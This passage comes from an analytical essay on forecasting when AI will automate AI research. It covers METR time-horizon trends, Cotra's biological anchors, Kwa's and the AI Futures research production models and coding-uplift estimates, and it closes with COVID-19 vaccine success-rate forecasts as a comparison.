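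The starting level is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size in the 27 hours would move every date in the first column by about four months. METR times tasks using only successful human attempts. Counting the failed ones raises the horizons by 28–47%, which would make the dates one or two months earlier.

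Random shocks widen the range further. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also did so more erratically, with K at roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI horizons followed this pattern, the chance of reaching one working month would be about 61% within a year and 87% within two, even if the growth rate were known exactly. These estimates extrapolate well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their study, and METR's original trend looked smooth, so the true spread may be narrower.

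Early in 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been too cautious. But the 27 hours reported in November is close to her median. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks. Growth from 5 to 27 hours in about a year is a doubling every five months, not every 3.6, which suggests that the same model would get different horizons on the old and new tasks. Forecasters should take the level and the growth rate from the same set of tasks.

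### Carrying an uncertain threshold through to a date

METR's data gives no reason to choose one working month as the threshold. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin seriously speeding up its own development at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, then acknowledged that there might be no such threshold.

A forecaster can still calculate a distribution. Suppose each threshold in the table has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the 3.6-month doubling time has a 50% chance of continuing, with 25% for each of the other two. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that reach the threshold by each date gives a 25% chance of the breakthrough by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028, 75% by the end of 2029 and 92% by the end of 2030. If there is also a 20% chance that no horizon on these tasks would be enough, the figures fall to 20%, 40%, 60% and 73%, and the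 median moves from 2028 to 2029.

These weights are invented, but even without them the table shows that the date depends more on the threshold than on the doubling time. The three doubling times give dates nine months apart when the threshold is fixed at one month, while the three thresholds give dates more than two years apart when the doubling time is fixed at 3.6 months.

### Biological anchors

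The best-known forecast with an uncertain threshold is the "biological anchors" report that Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Its measure is the computation used to train a model, and its threshold is the amount needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods.

Nobody knew that amount, so Cotra estimated it using six comparisons with biology. Two also appear in Davidson's estimates. One is the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the other is the computation done by evolution, which is the highest of the six. For others, Cotra assumed a system that computes about as much as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. That depends on whether it must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years, because longer tasks take more computation to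 practise. Each comparison gave a range of possible amounts, and Cotra combined the ranges into one distribution, weighting each by how plausible it seemed.

Cotra used trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to convert this distribution into dates. The computation a developer can buy in a given year is its budget multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of the distribution below what the developer can buy. With her inputs, that chance was about 8% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. Her overall median was 2050.

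In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. She had found that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one in her calculation, that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and that developers used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these corrections make computation 6 to 13 times cheaper, a drop that would take six to nine years at the rate she assumed prices would fall.

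That same year, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part in a tournament on existential risk. Some of its questions resembled Cotra's inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into her model:

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
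| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough computation by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050, later 2040 | about 2090 |

The difference in spending had the largest effect. Some of the gap in hardware prices exists because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts. The superforecasters also seem to have doubted the model itself. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance, with transformative AI defined as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year.

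Their spending forecast soon looked too cautious, since by 2023 a training run had already cost more than their median for 2024. However, they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and her slower forecast turned out to be her largest error.

According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main evidence was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, but she lowered its rate of progress because researchers can improve performance on a narrow test more easily than general ability. Later work found that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and much faster on hard ones such as training the leading models.

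An error in the assumed growth rate compounds each year. According to the review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needed a billion times the effective compute of GPT-3, reaching it from 2020 would take 16 years at the first rate and 9 at the second. Davidson's updated 2023 model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into that model in 2025, the median became 2030.

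The corrected date is less certain than it appears. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, in which case it could slow if good data ran short.

Cotra's distribution was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that she had used single values instead of distributions for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. She said she had spent the least time on algorithms. A range for annual gains in algorithmic efficiency that reflected this, say from 30% to 200%, would have given early dates much more weight.

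Critics disagree about the threshold, the amount of computation needed for AGI. Astral Codex Ten defends the report's biological comparisons because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the threshold is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither side can prove its case before AGI exists, but the defence shows only that the estimate changes little when some comparisons are removed, and they could all be wrong. People have been able to check the report's growth rates, but its corrected date of 2030 also depends on the threshold, which remains unchecked.

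### When a measure has no clear meaning

Astronomers who forecast the discovery of a habitable planet could specify its size and temperature beforehand, but AI forecasters have no such description of AGI. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI ability lacks a true scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but one more point on a test can be a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Lewis also notes that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Without a true scale, forecasters can usually still rank models, but they can't measure how far a model is from a threshold.

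Measuring tasks by how long they take humans has a similar defect to using test scores, though time looks like a better scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth measured while models were crossing this easier range will overstate progress elsewhere. Nobody has enough data to tell whether there is another unusually easy range, or an unusually hard one, between 27 hours and a working month.

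A 50% success rate can conceal large differences between tasks. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third. A model with a one-month horizon might likewise be reliable on some month-long projects and consistently fail at others.

The gap between test tasks and ordinary work is larger still. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the organization expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times that in Google's. At the current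 benchmark pace, horizons would take 18 months to grow 33-fold, but Naam argues that they are growing more slowly on real work.

The 80% standard probably exaggerates this gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours. Naam's figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes at 80%. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80%. Still, for a breakthrough defined by real work, such as Automated Coder, forecasters should probably add a year or more to dates taken from METR's trend, or extend a measure closer to the event, such as uplift.

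Acceleration may also be confined to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these subjects, computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress towards a breakthrough that depends on judgement may be following a slower trend that nobody has measured.

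Finally, models can become too capable for the tests to measure. On a test scored out of 100%, progress appears to stop when models get everything right. Time horizons have no maximum, but the estimates become unreliable once few tasks are hard enough to cause failures. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The problem was already present in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed completing only five of them, and the other times were estimates. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, was 2.3 times the central estimate.

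The harder tasks in the November update extended the range, but extending it again will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same for tasks of one working month would take 16,700 hours and cost more than $5 million. Two people working full time would need over four years to finish, but the trend reaches that threshold in less than ten months.

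## Models in which labour and computing power produce progress

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will keep driving it at the same rate, which is doubtful for AI. Companies can't keep expanding their staff and computing power as fast as they have, which should slow progress, but AI is doing a growing share of the research, which should speed it up. Recent forecasts account for both effects with a research production model, an equation that gives the speed of progress from labour, computing power and the progress already made. As AI improves, it contributes more of the labour, which leads to further improvement.

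The equation for progress includes computing power because AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, and with too few chips they couldn't test some of their ideas. Denain and Wu point out that before a model's final training run, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial data and trains other models that it never releases.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published one of the simplest models of this kind in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* follows the growth of software efficiency, S. If S doubles, developers need half as much computation for the same performance. Multiplying S by computing power, C, gives effective compute, which stands for the ability of the best AI. The main equation is

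dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks, and that AI does its share so quickly that it never delays the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it can do 99% of them, each gets a hundred times as much.

The exponents α and ζ (zeta) allow for diminishing returns. If α is 0.2, doubling the labour raises research output by only 15%. The last factor comes from Jones's equation, with 1 − β in place of φ. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency as research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.65, each fivefold gain in efficiency takes almost three times as much research as the one before.

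Another equation links automation to effective compute. Kwa uses an S-shaped logistic curve, which can be written as

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v.

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains in ability increase automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), so a high 1/v means slow automation.

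| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do, January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Growing difficulty of software progress, β | 0.3–1 |
| Combined returns to labour and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's share of those returns, α / (α + ζ) | 12–35% |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
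| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from these ranges. He gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. At the middle of each range, AI could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. Raising that share, f, to 99% increases f/(1 − f) from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold, which requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. At the initial pace of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. The full model gives a later date mainly because growth in labour and computing power slows from 2029.

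Kwa's growth assumptions for the next few years look cautious for the leading companies. OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and Anthropic's workforce has been growing 2.7-fold a year. But he spent only about 15 hours on the model and describes most of his ranges as educated guesses. He also doubts that the model can be tested against past data, because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

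### Why the labour share matters so little

The slowness of automation, 1/v, and the growing difficulty of software progress, β, have the largest effect on the date. In the rough calculation, lowering 1/v from 2.85 to 1.5 brings 99% automation forward to the end of 2028, and raising it to 4.2 delays it to May 2034. In Kwa's simulation, the median moves to 2034 if β is 0.9. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, the value at which AI needs a 37-fold gain in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% automation.

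Labour's share of the returns has little effect on research output, even though automation works by adding labour, because computing power is also growing fast. When AI can do half the tasks, a year of growth at the middle values raises effective labour about 3.5-fold, counting both new staff and further automation, while computing power grows 2.6-fold. Research output rises 2.4-fold that year if labour's share is 12%, and 2.6-fold if it is 35%.

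Automation alone also can't make progress keep speeding up in this model. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, effective labour grows roughly in proportion to S^v, so research output grows as S^(αv) and the growth rate of software efficiency changes as S^(αv − β). That rate would rise by itself only if αv were greater than β, but the highest αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.35/1.5, or 0.23, and the lowest β is 0.3. Growth therefore slows unless people keep adding labour and computing power.

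Kwa intended this caution. He also assumes that AI never does quite all the research, and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. He leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so he offers the model to forecast when AI research becomes automated, not what happens afterwards.

### What the AI Futures Model adds

Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's more ambitious *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has 33 parameters and aims to forecast the whole course from today's coding assistants to AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Both models have a feedback loop in which better AI adds research labour and research labour improves AI, but the *AI Futures Model* separates coding from research taste.

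For coding, the model divides the work into many tasks and assigns human programmers and AI to them as productively as possible. Once AI can do a task, it becomes more efficient at it as effective compute grows, rather than completing it instantly from the start. The logistic curve for automation approaches 105% instead of 100%, so AI eventually does all the coding, which Kwa's model rules out.

The coding labour and computing power together determine the rate of experiments, and multiplying this rate by research taste gives research effort. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best researcher about 3.7, so the best gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median. AI replaces researchers as its taste overtakes theirs. Its taste can then keep improving, which raises the value of each experiment even if the number of chips stays fixed.

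Runaway progress happens in this model if a doubling of effective compute improves AI's taste by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement. This condition held in 38% of simulations with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the authors. In his median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving.

The choice of equations can move the forecast by years. The project's earlier model, built for the *AI 2027* scenario, gave January 2027 for a milestone slightly more demanding than Automated Coder. The new model gave December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. About two of the five years' difference came from giving early AI assistance a smaller effect, and about one came from including computing power for experiments. Revised estimates of other parameters and slower expected growth in labour and computing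 power added roughly a year each.

AI assistance has a smaller effect in the new model partly because the new model corrects a mistake. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In Jones's equation, improvements get harder to find as software advances, so faster progress makes them harder to find sooner. With β at 0.65 and software efficiency otherwise growing fivefold a year, a permanent doubling of research output eventually puts software about eight months ahead of where it would have been, after which it grows at the old rate. AI therefore keeps accelerating progress only if its contribution keeps growing.

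### Setting the requirement for Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model still needs a threshold, the effective compute at which Automated Coder arrives. Until August 2026, the authors set this threshold by deciding what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimating when effective compute would be high enough to reach it. The estimate depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls this could move the arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

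For example, suppose the time horizon is now one hour and will next double in four months. A required horizon of one working year is about 11 doublings away, and one of 125 working years is about 18. If every doubling takes four months, the waits are 44 and 72 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the waits fall to 27 and 34 months. The shrinking intervals add up to 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite.

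Forecasters' actual requirements vary this widely. Lifland's was 125 years in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo cut his own from three years to one in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of an AI's time horizon to get easier because some future AI should outperform humans at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. A physicist who read the project's December announcement objected that an AI needs only a horizon longer than a human career to be superhuman. He argued that no finite system could have an infinite horizon, just as chess programs keep improving long after beating every human without becoming infinitely good. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon means only that AI can do things no human could do in any amount of time, as humans can do things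 mice never could. Kokotajlo called the physicist's view reasonable and noted that the model allows for it, with steady doublings and a lower horizon requirement.

Both sides expect AI to pass human ability, but the choice affects the forecast date. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, switching to steady doublings moved the forecast for Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster growth of the previous two years brought it forward to 2030.

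In August 2026, the authors added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They guess what revenue a company would have when it first achieves Automated Coder, and work back to the ability required. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

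The other, to which they give the most weight, is coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Setting the threshold for uplift takes less guesswork, because a company that would rather lose its programmers than its AI must be getting an enormous speed-up. They average the forecasts from the three approaches, each choosing his own weights. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three gave nearly the same date. He took some confidence from this agreement, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because he also guessed the inputs to all three.

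### A forecast from uplift alone

A simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a fixed rate, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

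| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| The requirement is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |

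The requirement of 32 is the full model's median, and raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by less than four months. This is a large improvement on time horizons, where plausible requirements differ by more than a hundredfold. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the current level and the doubling time.

Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably understated the benefit, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. Staff probably exaggerate, but this would make the trend look too fast only if the exaggeration grew over time. If they always reported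 three times the true gain, the doubling time would be the same.

A broader survey shows slower growth. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Over the first year, the gain doubled every seven months. The forecast for the second year implies a doubling only every 20 months, which would delay Automated Coder to late 2033. However, respondents were rating the value of their work, and coding uplift is closer to a measure of speed, for which they reported a larger change (3 times at the median). Their forecast is also weak evidence, because people have often underestimated AI progress.

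### From faster coding to faster research

If a company's programmers work four times as fast, its research speeds up by less than that, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and experiments still take computing power. In an analysis that some of his METR colleagues dispute, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff were adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate the overall effect. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, he calculates, each now achieves 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much.

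This result depends little on how easily code can replace other research work. If replacing other work with code is hard, researchers would shift time away from coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce 8 times as much code. They would then be 2.75 times as productive overall. If it is easy, they would code for most of the day, so AI need only have made them about five times as fast at coding, and they would be 2.9 times as productive. The two estimates are this close partly by luck, because the number of lines happens to have grown by about the factor (7.4) at which the effects cancel.

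The extra code may be worth less, though. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing, and researchers now write useful tools that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from an early METR trial, and if AI speeds up unimportant code the most. His final estimate is about 2.5.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more sceptical about the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the figure, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, and his low-confidence estimate was about 1.55 times.

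Kwa converts researcher productivity into research speed using Greenblatt's rule that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this rule, if computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require AI to make them 3.5 times as productive.

The exponent of 0.55 is higher than the maximum of 0.35 for labour in Kwa's own February model because Greenblatt's rule concerns researchers who work faster, while the February model treats automation like hiring more of them. Adding people helps less than speeding them up, since extra people get in each other's way and some steps have to wait for others. In the AI Futures Model, quadrupling the number of programmers is worth about as much as doubling everyone's speed. That discount halves the exponent of 0.55 to roughly 0.28,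 which is within Kwa's range. A forecaster will therefore underestimate the effect of a speed-up by putting it into an equation meant for headcount, and overestimate the effect of added headcount by using an equation meant for speed.

### Whether computing power limits what AI labour can do

Kwa and Greenblatt both multiply labour by computing power, which allows enough of one to make up for almost any shortage of the other. The AI Futures Model uses a formula with an adjustable degree of substitution:

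X = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

X is the rate of experiments, a is the weight on computing power, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing power replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Kwa's multiplication. If it is negative, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on what any amount of labour can achieve. With equal weights, the effect of adding labour without chips is:

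| Value of ρ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kwa's form) | 3.2 times the experiments | No limit |
| −0.155 (AI Futures median) | 2.9 times | 88 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited programmers, so these values are mostly judgement. The AI Futures 90% interval for research speed in that case runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace. Kwa thinks the ceiling hardly affects the arrival date, because the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold before 99% automation. The table supports this view if ρ is close to 0. But if ρ is nearer −1, ten times the labour would already bring research close to its ceiling. Economists building related models also have to guess. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that quadrupling a laboratory's research computing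 only doubles its pace.

The best evidence on how labour and computing power combine comes from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

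METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This matches what Greenblatt's rule gives for Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.5. Both estimates depend on data from Anthropic, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

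Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. If research labour and computing power both double, progress also doubles under Greenblatt's rule, but labour contributes only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and says this conclusion doesn't depend on Greenblatt's rule. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rebut this argument, since a company can expand its experiments faster than its final training runs.

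Tadepalli's argument matters for long-range forecasts. If much of the acceleration came from chips, it will fade when the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's supply. The argument matters less for the next year or two, while those companies are still expanding quickly.

METR's measurement can also be used to test Kwa's February model. With every input at the middle of its range, the model's growth in effective compute slows by about 6% during 2026, because research output rises too little to offset the growing difficulty. Even with β at its minimum of 0.3, growth speeds up by only about 25%, a factor of 1.25. METR's figure of 1.9 is far higher, and its lower estimate of 1.4 is also higher. One company's benchmark scores don't measure the whole field, but the model's settings seem to produce growth that is too slow, and 99% automation should probably come earlier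 than 2032.

Greenblatt also underestimated the speed-up, expecting a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this forecast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability instead of faster growth, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. He also quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures November forecast is about as early.

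Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, which she calls the naive extrapolation. This calculation omits an effect included in research production models, that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Whether acceleration continues depends on how much harder improvements become to find, and the evidence on this is poor. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. In that case, the models attribute progress to research labour that came from computing power, and AI researchers would contribute less than expected.

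### Unforeseen obstacles and missing ideas

These models treat progress as a smooth flow. Changing their parameters can make it faster or slower, but no setting represents an ability that current methods can't produce at any scale. A simulation can vary every parameter thousands of times and still assign no probability to such an obstacle. The AI Futures Model also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would push the forecast slightly later, at least where AI-generated data can't fully replace real data. AI's judgement and reliability may also improve more slowly than its technical skill and end up holding back everything else.

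Kwa answers that progress would stop completely only if growth in labour and computing power slowed around 2030, nobody found a better design, and the laboratories ran out of useful ways to spend their resources. The laboratories have already found several, including larger training runs, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning on longer tasks and more computation when a model answers. He thinks one or two more could keep progress going. Unless progress stops in this way or people deliberately slow it, he expects any reasonable forecasting model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036.

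Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, because developers have overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. In December 2025, he did take seriously the claims that models don't keep learning from experience after training and that they need far more data than people do. But he doubted that AI must overcome either limit before it can automate research. A company could pool what all its deployed models learn, update them often and quickly build new training exercises. He argued that faster research would then soon produce the missing ideas.

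Both replies rely on the past record. As a rule of thumb for how far to trust such a record, AI Futures suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's time-horizon data covers about seven years, so the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend breaks within two years and a 5/12 (42%) chance that it breaks within five. A break could also be a further acceleration, so the chance of a serious obstacle is lower. Even so, a forecaster should probably take at least 10% off these models' near-term probabilities, and more for dates in the 2030s.

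Kokotajlo's last argument, that automated research would soon supply missing ideas, depends on how effort turns into ideas. Suppose one idea is missing, the field has a one in three chance per year of finding it at today's rate of research, and research output grows 2.5-fold a year. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to research output, the chance of finding the idea within three years is over 99%. If each 1% increase in cumulative effort has the same chance of success, as Davidson assumes, steady growth keeps the yearly chance at one in three, and the three-year chance is 70%. Kokotajlo's view fits ideas that researchers can find by running many more familiar experiments. Davidson's assumption is safer when nobody knows what to look for, because a much larger search may mostly repeat approaches that have already failed.

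## Forecasts from effort and funding in medicine and fusion energy

Forecasters in medicine and energy have predicted first successes from the number of projects, how far each has got and how much money it has, which are similar to the inputs used to forecast AGI. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so these forecasts, unlike those of AGI, can already be checked against outcomes. COVID-19 vaccines provide the closest test.

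### A forecast from 235 vaccine candidates

In October 2020 the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, published *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), which estimated when a COVID-19 vaccine would first win approval. The paper counted approval, with or without conditions, by any regulator that the World Health Organization (WHO) classes as "stringent", but not emergency authorisation. It also counted trial results good enough for approval, because some developers might never apply to such a regulator.

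They listed 235 vaccine candidates with the technology, stage of development and funding of each. A vaccine normally goes through laboratory and animal studies (the preclinical stage) and then three phases of human trials. The last phase tests whether it protects thousands of volunteers, and a regulator then reviews the results. Of the candidates, 196 had not yet entered human trials.

McDonnell and colleagues approached 80 vaccine experts, and 16 agreed to an interview. Eight came from industry, four from universities and four from public bodies. The interviewers showed them historical success rates and asked how a well-funded COVID-19 vaccine would differ:

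| Stage | Simple vaccines, historical | Complex vaccines, historical | Experts' forecast for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 40% | 40% | 66% |
| Phase 1 | 70% | 50% | 78% |
| Phase 2 | 45% | 20% | 67% |
| Phase 3 | 70% | 60% | 46% |
| Regulator's review | – | – | 74% |
| Preclinical to end of phase 3 | 9% | 2% | 16% |

The experts expected developers to rush candidates through the early phases, shifting more failures to phase 3. Their figures give a 24% chance of success from the start of phase 1 to the end of phase 3, close to the historical 22% for simple vaccines. Each figure is based on only four to eight numerical answers. Later interviewees saw the average of earlier answers about each technology, so the 16 opinions were not fully independent.

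The chance of passing phase 3 was 64% for vaccines made from a piece of viral protein, 48% for RNA vaccines (which instruct the body's cells to make the protein), and 21% for DNA vaccines. Companies had sold protein vaccines for years, but no regulator had licensed an RNA vaccine.

Funding mostly affected speed. Candidates with more than $400 million of outside money moved 20% faster than large drug companies' candidates without it, but were no more likely to succeed. Small companies and universities had 178 of the candidates. They took three times as long to complete the preclinical stage and phase 1, and their chance of getting through both was 95% lower. With the experts' success rates, that chance is 0.66 × 0.78 × 0.05, or 2.6%. In the model, a large company would buy any candidate that got through.

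Each result also changed the odds for other vaccines with the same technology. The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions Methodology* gives the rule:

P′ = P + C × (A − P).

P is the original chance of passing a phase, A is the share of candidates with the same technology that have passed it so far, and C sets how strongly their outcomes are linked. C was 12.5% for RNA vaccines and 50% for viral-vector vaccines, which use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into cells. If the first RNA vaccine to finish phase 3 succeeded, the chance for the others rose from 48% to 54.5%, and if it failed, their chance fell to 42%. For the main type of viral vector, a first success raised the chance for the others from 53% to 76.5%, and a first failure lowered it to 26.5%.

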